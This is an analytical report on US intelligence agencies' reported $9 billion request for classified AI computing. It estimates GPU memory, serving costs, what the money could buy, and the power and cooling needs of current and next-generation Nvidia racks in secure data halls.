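The Times attributed the request to current and former US officials and named none of them. It gave most of the details about infrastructure without a separate source, though they presumably came from the same people. Most of its claims fit what is known from elsewhere:

| Claim in the Times | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| The $9 billion is partly for infrastructure that can support Grace Blackwell | None in public, and the Times gives no split between chips and buildings |
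| In past years the agencies did not set aside enough money for suitable facilities | Plausible, since they drew up their fiscal 2024 requests largely before ChatGPT came out |
| The agencies run their classified models mainly on AWS | Fits the CIA and NSA contracts, but AWS's share is not public |
| Even with immediate funding, AWS and other providers would need significant time to build data centers with the chips | Fits the estimate of 14 to 26 months for a secure hall, and the longer waits for large grid connections |
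| Companies can't quickly upgrade commercial data centers for classified work | Fits the SCIF rules, which allow conversion but can make it slow and expensive |
| The newest versions of ChatGPT require the superchip | Mixed |

Congress still had to approve the money. According to the Times, experts expected the agencies to need even more later.

White House spokesperson Steven Cheung declined to discuss the shortage. He complained of leaks and "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but did not deny that the request existed. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment because the work was classified. ODNI, the CIA and the NSA also declined, and Nvidia did not reply. The Times quoted Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, who wanted the agencies to get the best chips and models sooner, but he did not confirm the $9 billion.

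Public budget documents don't show how the $9 billion would be funded. Congress gave the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. A $9 billion purchase would be more than a tenth of that. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 was $81.9 billion, only $3.8 billion more, and the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) leaves the details to a classified annex. The $9 billion may therefore be spread over several years or come from another budget.

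One candidate appeared in June, when the White House asked Congress for extra defense money. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) requests $12.1 billion for "other classified programs". CSIS, a Washington research institute, assumed in *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* that only $1 billion of this was for the war with Iran. The remaining $11.1 billion could include a large chip purchase, but nothing public connects the two.

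The Times reported only that the request was "intended in part" for infrastructure, but several later articles overstated the share for buildings. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* reported that most of the funding was for construction. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reported that the $9 billion would fund specialized federal data centers, and *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check* reported that "much of" the total was for infrastructure. Ynetnews also credits The Information, a technology news site, so it may have had another source, but it does not attribute the claim about construction to anyone.

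### Whether the newest ChatGPT needs the superchip

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on April 23, 2026, about a month before the Times article, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Nvidia confirms that the model runs on GB200 NVL72 racks. Nvidia also reported that OpenAI trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February, entirely on those racks. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI used both NVL72 racks and older Hopper machines. Nvidia does not specify which machines OpenAI used for training and which for answering users.

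This is good evidence of where OpenAI chose to run its models, but weaker evidence that they can't run anywhere else. A model can't run on a machine with too little memory for its weights, but an operator can usually add more machines. At 80 gigabytes each, the 2,560 Hopper GPUs in Venado at Los Alamos would hold more than 200 terabytes. That is enough for 136 copies of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, including headroom, so GPT-5.5 would fit unless it needed more than about 136 times as much memory as that model.

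Software is a more likely obstacle. OpenAI has to divide a model among the GPUs and tune its calculations for a particular chip. If it had done this for GPT-5.5 only on Blackwell, preparing a Hopper version could have taken months of engineering and testing for a few customers on air-gapped networks. The agencies would then have needed the superchip in practice, because OpenAI would not have supplied a version that ran well on their older hardware.

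The Times reported that Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but can also run on the previous generation. Ynetnews restated this more strongly, saying that Mythos can run "efficiently" on the older chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* more cautiously reports that Mythos also runs on older chips and was supposedly the only short-term fix. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain threat. But parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 that June, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*.

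### Memory and low-precision arithmetic

The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example stored each weight in one byte, or eight bits. Blackwell GPUs can also calculate directly with four-bit numbers, which halves the memory the weights need.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, too few to cover all the weights in a model accurately. Developers therefore divide the weights into small groups and store a scaling factor for each group. One common format can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. With a scaling factor of 0.01, weights of 0.06, 0.021 and −0.004 become 6, 2 and −0.5. When the GPU multiplies these by the scaling factor, it gets 0.06, 0.02 and −0.005. The rounding errors can make a model slightly worse, though developers can reduce the damage by accounting for the format during training.

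OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, in a four-bit format. The larger one has about 120 billion parameters, so its weights fill roughly 60 gigabytes, and Nvidia confirms that the model fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. At two bytes per parameter, the same weights would fill 240 gigabytes and need at least three such GPUs.

Hopper GPUs can store four-bit weights too, but have to convert them to a wider format before multiplying. They save the memory without gaining the extra arithmetic speed. An agency with older GPUs could therefore hold a larger model than its memory suggests:

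| Machine | GPU memory | Machines needed at one byte per parameter | Machines needed at four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100 GPUs | 640 gigabytes | 3 | 2 |
| Server with 8 H200 GPUs | 1,128 gigabytes | 2 | 1 |
| Air-cooled server with 8 B200 GPUs (Blackwell) | 1,440 gigabytes | 2 | 1 |
| NVL72 rack | 13,400 gigabytes | About a ninth of a rack | About an eighteenth |

The table assumes a model with a trillion parameters and Baseten's 50 percent headroom, so the model needs 1,500 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, or 750 at four bits. Any of these machines might be able to run it.

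### Why the same reply can cost much more on older machines

A machine's cost per reply depends largely on how many people it can serve at once. Each time a GPU reads the weights, it can use them to produce a token for every conversation in progress, but it has to read each conversation's cache separately. If memory bandwidth is the limit, the time needed to give every user one more token is:

time = (size of weights + number of conversations × cache per conversation) ÷ total memory bandwidth

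Suppose the weights fill 500 gigabytes, each conversation needs a 5-gigabyte cache, and the model uses all its weights for every token. An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second and a Blackwell GPU 8. The machines could then serve this many people:

| Machine | Users at 30 tokens a second | Tokens a second per GPU | Users at 100 tokens a second | Tokens a second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 GPUs | 125 | 469 | 0 | 0 |
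| 8 air-cooled B200 GPUs | 188 | 705 | 28 | 350 |
| NVL72 rack | 2,580 | 1,075 | 1,052 | 1,461 |

At 30 tokens a second per user, somewhat faster than most people read, each GPU in the rack does 2.3 times as much work as an H200 and 1.5 times as much as an air-cooled B200. An agency could accept that difference. At 100 tokens a second, the H200 server can't keep up with even one user, because reading the weights takes 13 milliseconds and each token has to be ready in 10. The air-cooled B200 server can serve 28 users, but each of its GPUs does less than a quarter of the work of one in the rack.

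Linking several H200 servers together could make them faster, since each would read a smaller part of the weights, but the slower connections between servers would cancel some of the gain.

The cache size is invented, and the calculation ignores the time spent on arithmetic and exchanging data. It also counts every weight as used each time, but many large models, including gpt-oss, have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialized parts, or experts. An older server with few users therefore has less to read and can answer faster than the table shows. With thousands of users, though, the machine needs nearly all the experts at once. If they are spread over 72 GPUs, each token's data has to go to the GPUs holding its experts and back many times, which again favors a fast link.

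Speed matters most for AI agents, which may write a lot between human instructions. A 200,000-token task takes almost two hours at 30 tokens a second and 33 minutes at 100. An analyst asking for a one-page summary would barely notice the difference.

Nvidia's published comparisons vary widely. Nvidia says that on MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, the GB200 NVL72 trained the largest model three times as fast as Hopper systems, with nearly twice the performance per dollar, and that the GB300 was more than four times as fast. If the test used equal numbers of GPUs, the first two figures imply that each GB200 GPU cost roughly one and a half times as much as a Hopper one. For running finished models, Nvidia claims that the GB200 NVL72 can cut the cost per million tokens to one thirty-fifth of the previous generation's and produce 50 times as many tokens per second per megawatt.

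The serving claims come from the seller and don't specify the model or how fast it had to reply. Very large ratios are still possible, because in the example above the older server's cost per token rises steeply as the required speed approaches that server's limit. Nvidia can therefore get almost any ratio by choosing the speed. The range of 1.5 to 2.3 at 30 tokens a second is probably a better guide for an agency that mainly wants to answer analysts' questions, while the larger ratios are more relevant to one that wants fast agents.

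A machine that costs 35 times as much per token can still run the model, so the officials' complaint is probably about speed, cost and OpenAI's support for older hardware.

### Other hardware the agencies could use

An agency can avoid liquid cooling by buying Blackwell GPUs in air-cooled servers. An eight-GPU server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so one would fit in each cabinet of a typical cloud hall designed for 15 to 20 kilowatts per cabinet. Nine servers hold 72 GPUs and draw about 129 kilowatts, nearly the same power as an NVL72 rack. The servers need no coolant pipes or heavy busways, and an operator could install them in an existing classified hall a few at a time.

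This option doesn't help a site that is short of electricity. It also limits each fast group to eight GPUs, and OpenAI would still have to support that arrangement. But it means a lack of water pipes alone can't explain a lack of Blackwell GPUs on classified networks.

H100 and H200 servers have similar advantages and may be easier to get because they are older. They suit models that already run on Hopper, such as o3 at Los Alamos, but for the newest models they would be slower and use more of a hall's limited power for each reply.

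Amazon could also install more of its own Trainium chips in the classified regions it runs. It would not have to wait for Nvidia's racks, though Trainium also needs power and space. Only the developer of a closed model can adapt it for a different chip, so the agencies could not do this work themselves. Amazon has not disclosed how many Trainium chips its Secret and Top Secret regions hold, if any.

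Some parts of the government planned to own more of their machines. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a separate Pentagon request for data centers and chips that the government would control directly. FedScoop's *FBI plans to expand its AI infrastructure* reports that the FBI sought three rack-scale AI systems, ten servers for running models, and other equipment under contracts capped at a combined $88 million.

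An agency that owns its equipment becomes responsible for the building that houses it. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal AI Turns to Factories as Cloud Limits Emerge* (2026) reports that Nathan Bennett of the technology company Sterling told an industry discussion in April 2026 that the first step was to secure power and the ability to run the equipment. Other speakers came from Nvidia and Dell, which sell such systems, so the discussion's enthusiasm for them is unsurprising, but Bennett's point about power is sound regardless of commercial interest.

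The quickest workaround was to use unclassified networks, where commercial data centers already had the chips. The Times reported that agencies could work on certain problems this way, but that former intelligence officials feared exposing classified information. Even a question made up entirely of public facts can reveal whom an agency is watching or what it fails to understand. It would be fairly safe to translate foreign newspapers or check open-source software on these networks, but not to search intercepted messages.

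### What the classified clouds offered

By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to deploy their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, but the Pentagon was still short of usable computing capacity. DefenseScoop lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The official who described the agreements said the remaining obstacles included computing capacity and authorizations to operate systems and connect them to networks.

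Google's air-gapped product, Google Distributed Cloud, was already approved for Secret and Top Secret work, but its capacity for classified work was limited, according to DIGITIMES's summary of a report by The Information. Google and the Pentagon were discussing whether to add racks of GPUs or Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). The TPUs would have been the first to run in an accredited classified environment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*.

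Google had TPUs in its commercial data centers, but rules barred some of them from certain classified settings, and buying more chips would not have changed that. TradingPedia's *US Officials Talk AI Capacity With Google CEO Pichai* (2026), a retelling of another Times report, describes officials looking for ways to approve the TPUs faster.

The other providers disclosed even less about the GPUs in their classified regions. So outsiders can't check how many agencies were waiting for machines or whether any Grace Blackwell racks were already running on classified networks when the Times article appeared.

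Contracts were another obstacle. The Times reported that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, although the agency is part of the Defense Department. Even with enough racks, the NSA would have needed a separate deal to use GPT-5.5 on its classified networks.

### What $9 billion could buy

Amazon's government plan, at $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, is the closest comparison. At that ratio, $9 billion would pay for 234 megawatts, or 1,800 NVL72 racks at 130 kilowatts each. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Blackstone to Create AI Cloud Firm With In-House Chips* (2026) describes a $25 billion project by a joint venture of Google and the investment firm Blackstone to build 500 megawatts of computing capacity by 2027. At that ratio, $9 billion would buy 180 megawatts, though the comparison is loose because the venture will use TPUs.

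Both totals need the same allowances for reserve power, supporting equipment and cooling as Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts.

| Assumption | Power | NVL72 racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's ratio, nothing but the racks uses power | 234 megawatts | 1,800 | 130,000 |
| Amazon's ratio, all of it IT power | 234 megawatts | about 1,460 | about 105,000 |
| Amazon's ratio, total supply | 234 megawatts | about 1,220 | about 88,000 |
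| Google and Blackstone's ratio, all of it IT power | 180 megawatts | about 1,125 | about 81,000 |
| Google and Blackstone's ratio, total supply | 180 megawatts | about 940 | about 67,500 |

A range of 900 to 1,500 racks is therefore reasonable if the money has to cover both the computers and the buildings.

Nvidia does not publish a price for the rack, but reported talks over a campus in Ohio can serve as an indirect check. Smith (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion to help OpenAI lease the campus, excluding chips, and that a separate deal for chips could reach $350 billion. If the $9 billion were split in the same proportion, $5.25 billion would go to computers and $3.75 billion to the site. The $5.25 billion would cover 1,460 racks at about $3.6 million for each rack and its supporting equipment, or 1,050 racks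 if the true cost were $5 million each.

This split probably overstates the cost of buildings, because the guarantee covers a lease as well as construction debt, and rent can include years of financing costs. Amazon's commitment in Indiana, which probably excludes most of the computers, is about $6 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 234 megawatts would cost about $1.5 billion, or 16 percent of the $9 billion. Even if security requirements doubled the cost of construction, buildings would account for about a third of the request.

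Given these comparisons, Ynetnews's report that most of the money was for buildings is unlikely to be correct. At Indiana's rate, $5 billion of construction would provide roughly 800 megawatts. The remaining $4 billion would buy about 1,100 racks at $3.6 million each, which would need only 160 megawatts. The report could be right only if classified halls cost several times as much as Amazon's or the government wanted to build far ahead of its chip purchases.

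The government could also use the racks through a cloud contract without owning them. Amazon or another provider would buy the equipment, then recover its cost through charges that also cover staff, electricity and profit. Electricity would be a fairly small part of the total. Running 234 megawatts for a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour costs $164 million, or about $820 million over five years. The agencies would probably get fewer racks for their $9 billion than the table shows, but might be able to replace them sooner.

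Even the lowest estimate is large compared with one measure of current use. The official quoted by DefenseScoop put the Pentagon's agentic workflows at 894 million tokens a day, an average of about 10,300 a second. In the example above, one NVL72 rack produces 77,400 tokens a second at the slower speed. The Pentagon figure covers only part of the government's use, and real models, busy hours and long prompts would require more capacity, but probably not 900 racks. The request makes more sense if the agencies expected use to grow very quickly, or wanted to train and test models as well as use them.

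### Chips, or places to put them

The whole order of 234 megawatts would have been small for Nvidia, about 2 percent of the more than 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems that OpenAI has committed to. The two companies had already built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 NVL72 racks, roughly what $9 billion might buy. Clusters of this size existed by May 2026, but in data centers that could not hold Top Secret data.

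Chips were still scarce. The Times reported that Anthropic had suffered outages and at times rationed use of its chatbot because demand exceeded supply. An agency that had not budgeted for racks could not expect a thousand to be available. But the Defense Production Act allows the government to put its orders ahead of commercial ones, and Amazon is among the world's largest buyers of AI chips. Those advantages help in getting chips, but neither the government nor Amazon can get a finished substation or an accredited hall by moving up a queue.

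The Times' account of the delay supports the same conclusion. The paper reported that the agencies would face a significant wait even if Congress provided the money at once, because AWS and other providers would have to build data centers. If the agencies already had suitable empty halls, they could start using racks within weeks or months of delivery.

Some evidence suggests that existing halls had at least a little room. The administration was moving $800 million from other programs to get computing capacity sooner, which would achieve little if no classified site could take another server. Air-cooled Blackwell servers and liquid-to-air cabinets could fit in some older halls. If providers had not installed them, the reason may have been cost, a lack of spare electricity or the lack of a firm order.

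The agencies were probably short mainly of cleared halls with enough power and cooling, and had too few chips partly because they had nowhere to put them. The underlying cause was late funding, since neither providers nor agencies build large secure halls until the money is committed. This conclusion relies heavily on accounts from unnamed officials. An inventory of the GPUs and unused megawatts in the classified regions could overturn it, but the providers keep that information secret.

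The order of spending therefore matters. If the agencies bought $5.25 billion of racks and stored them for a year while contractors finished the halls, they would lose a fifth of the racks' value, or more than $1 billion, assuming a five-year working life. With a three-year life, they would lose $1.75 billion. A hall that stands empty also costs money, but at Indiana's rate a hall costs far less than the racks, and it can still be useful when Nvidia replaces them with a newer model.

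## June to December 2026: new classified capacity and the next generation of racks

Between June and December 2026, the White House ordered a plan for more secure computing, and Amazon, CoreWeave and Nvidia announced new capacity for classified work. Some Secret-level services were already running. The largest plan was probably for 2027 and 2028, when Nvidia expected to be selling racks that draw much more power than Grace Blackwell racks.

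### The June memorandum

On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. He gave his science adviser and budget director 90 days, until September 3, to write a roadmap for giving every national security agency enough advanced computing. They had to work with the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA. The roadmap was supposed to include new high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI.

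The order has a deadline and names the officials responsible, unlike the similar item in the 2025 AI Action Plan. But it has no target in megawatts or GPUs, and the new facilities depend on money from Congress. By early December the White House did not appear to have published the roadmap, though officials may have finished it and kept it classified.

Agencies also had until October 3 to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt models from several developers. They may not need a separate machine for each model. Five models the size of the trillion-parameter example need 7,500 gigabytes, including headroom, which is a little over half the GPU memory in one NVL72 rack. The models would share the rack's GPUs, so each would serve fewer users than if it had the rack to itself.

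The directive also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system they depend on. An air gap already prevents a model's developer from switching it off remotely, but a cloud company that owns the building controls the breakers and coolant pumps. A contract can forbid the company to turn them off but can't physically prevent it. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, the former NSA data scientist whom the Times quoted in May, describes managing this kind of dependence as the directive's purpose.

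The president also told the agencies to develop partnerships with willing AI companies by October 3. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff and with the physical security of data centers. Faster vetting would help anyone opening a classified data hall, because there is a backlog of clearances.

### Amazon's Secret cloud and its credits

On June 30, AWS announced Secret Cloud for Industry, a service for defense contractors. According to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*, contractors could for the first time run their own classified work in the Secret regions that the Defense Department uses. Mitchell (2026), in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*, called the service Secret-West, which apparently refers to the western region that AWS had announced in 2025.

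DISA had already granted the service a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, and Northrop Grumman had deployed classified work on it. Oracle had announced a similar cloud, but said in March that it was still going through security testing (Oracle, 2026). The company expected authorization for Secret work by the summer and for Top Secret work later.

AWS does not appear to have disclosed how many GPUs contractors can use, or which kind. More customers could in principle make the Secret regions cheaper to run. In the earlier example, 16 customers with unrelated swings in demand needed 50 percent more GPUs than their average use, while 100 such customers would need 20 percent more. But customers have to share machines for this to work, and Microsoft says in its explanation of Level 6 that non-federal customers need physically separate equipment. If that applies to contractors, they could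 share the building's spare power and cooling with government users but not its spare GPUs.

The same day, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, also developed with AWS, for Secret data about nuclear weapons. According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data*, it will connect the laboratories, plants and production sites of the nuclear weapons complex. The cloud had launched but had not yet received its first work from the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI program. Neither service would much help analysts who need Top Secret systems.

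AWS offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030. Agencies can earn them by moving qualifying work to AWS under its existing contract. If they used the full amount, the credits would average about $230 million a year, more than the $148 million a year that AWS bid for the CIA's cloud contract in 2013.

The credits lower an agency's bill but add no racks or electricity, and the agencies that use them will increase the load on the classified regions. Much of the work they move may be ordinary databases, which don't need GPUs but still need power and cooling.

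An agency could still use the credits to make room for AI in its own accredited hall. If it moved out enough old servers to free 500 kilowatts, it could run two NVL72 racks there with liquid-to-air cabinets, as in the earlier retrofit example. It would have to buy the racks separately.

### CoreWeave and Leidos

On July 30, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents GPUs to leading AI developers, announced a partnership with the defense contractor Leidos. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions* reported that CoreWeave would provide its computing platform inside data centers accredited as SCIFs. Leidos would help with accreditation, connect the platform to the agencies' other systems and deal with the customers.

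The companies described an intention, and no site, GPU count or opening date appears to be public. It is also unclear whether the accredited halls already exist. If they do, CoreWeave will have to work with their existing power and cooling. Otherwise, the companies face roughly the 14 to 26 months estimated earlier for a secure hall.

The planned services include training models as well as running them. A training hall needs equipment to handle the rapid power swings described earlier, so an existing SCIF with enough power might still be unsuitable.

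Constantin (2026) wrote in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint was clearance, not chips. This is plausible for CoreWeave, which already buys GPUs in large numbers, and it fits the evidence about the $9 billion request. However, a cleared hall can still lack electricity or cooling.

### Amazon's plan for 100,000 GPUs

The largest announcement came in August, when Amazon said that it and Nvidia planned to build "AI factories" for the US government, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs for work at Impact Level 6 and above. Amazon did not specify the type of GPU, the sites, the electrical power or how the GPUs would be divided between Secret work and higher levels.

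The government part of the plan has no separate date. In the same announcement, Amazon said it would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs worldwide in 2027 and 2028, including in AI factories. The 100,000 GPUs are probably part of that total and would make up 5 percent of it.

If Amazon used GB200 NVL72 racks, the power would work out as follows:

1. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,390 racks.
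2. At 130 kilowatts each, the racks draw about 180 megawatts.
3. Adding 14 kilowatts of storage and networking per rack brings the total to 200 megawatts.
4. With a reserve of 10 percent, the site needs about 222 megawatts of IT power.
5. Epoch AI's factor of 1.2 for cooling and other building loads brings the total supply to about 267 megawatts.

Amazon's 100,000 GPUs would need more than three times the 65 megawatts that the NSA planned for computing at its Utah center. They would use a sixth to a fifth of the 1.3 gigawatts that Amazon promised government customers in 2025, but Amazon has not said whether the GPUs are part of that plan. The load would probably be split among several regions, so no single site would need a 267-megawatt connection.

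By 2027, however, Amazon is more likely to be installing Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In the August announcement, Amazon also said it would offer Vera, the CPU Nvidia pairs with Rubin. If the government's 100,000 GPUs are Rubin rather than Blackwell, they could need much more power.

### Evidence of demand, and what was running by December

The NSA was expanding its testing of AI models during the same months. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in a voluntary government testing program. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Computing was the largest cost in a September 2026 account of the NSA's spending on AI testing.

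Testing can use a lot of computing because evaluators run the same tasks many times. Suppose they test five models on 10,000 tasks, running each task ten times per model and using 200,000 tokens per run. That comes to 100 billion tokens. The NVL72 rack in the earlier example produces 77,400 tokens a second, so it would need about 15 days.

The inputs are invented, but they suggest a handful of racks could support a large testing program. High spending on testing is therefore good evidence that the NSA needs GPUs, but it does little to show that the agency needs a thousand racks. Some of the testing may also run on unclassified machines.

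The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates US spy satellites, already had its own testing environment. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* describes it as a group of GPUs on which the office experiments with AI models. The type and number of GPUs are not public.

By early December there was also no public report of a Grace Blackwell rack running in a Secret or Top Secret region. This is weak evidence that none was running, since the agencies and the cloud companies keep such details secret. The $9 billion had not appeared as a separate item in a public budget document, so it was unclear whether Congress had approved any of it.

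### What the next racks need

The GB300, also called Blackwell Ultra, needs only about 10 kilowatts more than the GB200, so a hall with modest spare power can house either.

Rubin is a bigger step. Each cabinet still holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, but when Jensen Huang presented Rubin in January 2026, he said it used twice the power of Grace Blackwell. Analysts' estimates from around that time are somewhat lower, at about 190 kilowatts in an efficient setting and 230 in the fastest. These estimates are for planning, and an engineer would need the manufacturer's figures for the exact model.

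Rubin Ultra would use a new rack design. In March 2025, Huang presented a 600-kilowatt version with 144 GPU packages in one cabinet, planned for the second half of 2027. Nvidia could still change the design before then.

Here is the August plan again with each type of rack. The last column uses the same allowances for supporting equipment, reserve power and cooling as before.

| Rack | Power of each rack | Racks for 100,000 GPUs | Power for the racks alone | Total supply |
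|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 130 kilowatts | about 1,390 | 181 megawatts | 267 megawatts |
| GB300 NVL72 | 142 kilowatts | about 1,390 | 197 megawatts | 289 megawatts |
| Rubin, efficient setting | 190 kilowatts | about 1,390 | 264 megawatts | 378 megawatts |
| Rubin, fastest setting | 230 kilowatts | about 1,390 | 319 megawatts | 452 megawatts |
| Rubin Ultra, as presented in 2025 | 600 kilowatts | about 695 | 417 megawatts | 582 megawatts |

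The table counts each package as one GPU. Amazon probably did the same, since Nvidia counts GPUs that way in its Blackwell racks. Nvidia has sometimes counted each chip inside a package instead, and a Rubin Ultra package has four. By that count, 100,000 GPUs would fill only about 174 Rubin Ultra racks.

For the building, the main differences are in how much power and coolant must reach each cabinet:

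| | GB200 | Rubin | Rubin Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | 120 to 135 kilowatts | 190 to 230 kilowatts | 600 kilowatts |
| Supply to the rack | 415 or 480 volts AC | 415 or 480 volts AC | 800 volts DC |
| Current in each main conductor | 184 amperes at 415 volts | 264 to 320 amperes at 415 volts | 750 amperes |
| Heat that goes into the coolant | 115 kilowatts | Nearly all | Nearly all |
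| Coolant flow, if it warms by 10°C | about 170 liters a minute | 285 to 345 liters a minute | about 900 liters a minute |

The 50-volt busbar in a 230-kilowatt Rubin rack has to carry 4,600 amperes, up from 2,640 in a GB200 rack. The same bar would give off three times as much heat at that current, so Nvidia cools the Rubin busbar with liquid. A 600-kilowatt Rubin Ultra rack would need 12,000 amperes at 50 volts, so Nvidia plans to bring 800 volts DC into the rack.

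A hall with AC busways would need equipment to convert the supply to 800 volts DC, either in a separate power room or in cabinets beside the racks. It would also need different breakers, because direct current doesn't regularly drop to zero. Alternating current does so 120 times a second, which helps a breaker put out the arc that forms when it opens.

A shielded SCIF needs power-line filters suited to 800 volts DC if the converters are outside the shield. Placing the converters inside may allow the existing AC filters to be kept, but it takes up accredited floor space and adds some heat.

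**Cooling.** Rubin racks have no fans, so they put almost no heat into the room. The 52-rack hall needed about 1.6 megawatts of air cooling, while a hall of 36 Rubin racks would need only about half a megawatt, for the supporting equipment. This makes a secure hall simpler, because it needs less air-handling equipment and has fewer or smaller ducts to protect.

The coolant can still enter at 45°C, so dry coolers work as well for Rubin as for Grace Blackwell. But each Rubin rack needs up to twice the flow, so a CDU that serves eight GB300 racks could serve only four or five Rubin racks with the same margin.

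Rubin racks would be harder to cool in halls with liquid-to-air cooling. Supermicro's 200-kilowatt sidecar could cool one only in the efficient setting. Microsoft's second heat exchanger, with a capacity of more than 240 kilowatts, could handle either setting, but all the rack's heat would enter the room, about as much as 20 ordinary racks give off.

Rubin's extra copper, coolant and power equipment will probably make its rack heavier than the 1,500-kilogram GB300 rack. At 2,000 kilograms, a cabinet of the same size would press on the floor with about 3,000 kilograms per square meter, a third more than the GB300. A concrete slab may be able to carry that, but supports under a raised floor could need replacing. Rubin Ultra would need its own structural check.

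### Whether a Grace Blackwell hall can take them

A hall built for Grace Blackwell should be able to hold Rubin racks if the operator accepts fewer of them and upgrades the connections to each one. The ten-megawatt hall described earlier had 7,500 kilowatts left for computers, enough for 52 GB200 racks with their supporting equipment. The same power would run 36 Rubin racks at their efficient setting or 30 at their fastest.

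The hall would still do more work with fewer racks. Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second for each Rubin GPU, compared with 8 for Blackwell. Together, the 30 to 36 Rubin racks could read between 47,500 and 57,000 terabytes a second, while the 52 GB200 racks could read about 30,000. When memory bandwidth limits how fast a model replies, the Rubin racks would produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much output in total.

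The hall's total cooling capacity would also be nearly adequate. The Rubin racks would put about 6.9 megawatts of heat into the coolant, 15 percent more than the GB200 racks. The rows would be harder to upgrade, because each rack position needs larger hoses, more coolant flow and heavier wiring. The 192 kilowatts of busway capacity that HPE suggests for a GB300 rack would just cover a Rubin rack in the efficient setting, with no room for peaks.

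Rubin Ultra is a poor fit for the hall. There is enough electricity for 11 of the racks, but the operator would have to replace most of the power distribution and much of the piping. In a classified hall, that could mean new openings in the perimeter, another review and months of downtime.

### Slow accreditation and designs that allow for it

If an agency ordered a secure hall in June 2026, shortly after the Times report, and it took 14 to 26 months to open, it would be ready between August 2027 and August 2028. Nvidia planned to ship Rubin in the second half of 2026 and Rubin Ultra a year later. A hall designed only for GB200 racks would therefore be at least one generation behind when it opened.

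Late racks would still be useful, since an agency with no classified GPUs gains more from a working GB200 than from a Rubin rack it can't install. But the agency would get only about half to two-thirds of Rubin's memory bandwidth for the same electricity. Developers might also tune their newest models for Rubin and take longer to support older machines, as may already have happened with GPT-5.5 and Hopper.

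The cheapest precaution is to make the parts that are hard to change larger than the first racks need. Eight Rubin racks in the fastest setting need supply and return pipes about 17 centimeters across, compared with 12 for eight GB200 racks. The larger pipes have twice the area but are only 41 percent wider, and they need no additional openings in the secure perimeter. Spare conduits can similarly leave room for later power cables.

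The first racks don't need larger pipes, busways and floor supports, so installing them from the start adds cost. At the rate of Amazon's Indiana project, about $6 billion per gigawatt, a ten-megawatt building costs roughly $60 million before security work. Spending another 20 percent on these upgrades would add $12 million, a little more than the price of three racks at the $3.6 million assumed earlier. The extra spending is probably worthwhile if it lets the hall take one more generation of racks, since the 52 racks inside it cost about $187 million.

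An operator should be more careful about installing equipment for Rubin Ultra now, because its design could change and 800-volt converters bought in 2026 might not suit the final version. Leaving an empty, accessible room for the converters next to the hall, with a route for the cables, would be safer.

Agencies can also delay choosing racks, since much of the work to accredit the building can proceed before anyone picks a GPU. A contract that specifies megawatts and computing performance, with a right to substitute newer racks, would let the agency choose a few months before the hall opens. The TEMPEST specialist and the accrediting official would need to know the largest power load and the likely equipment early, so that a change within those limits would not restart their review.

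The computers themselves will still need authorization. An operator could speed this up by running the first few Rubin racks in an unclassified hall with the same software and cooling controls, and giving the assessor the results before the accredited hall is ready.

Finally, the operator can fill the hall in stages. If the first 20 positions hold GB300 racks and their supporting equipment, they use about 3.1 of the 7.5 megawatts available. The remaining power could later run 21 Rubin racks in the efficient setting. The agency would get working GPUs on the first day and newer ones a year later, as long as the builder had sized the other rows for Rubin racks.
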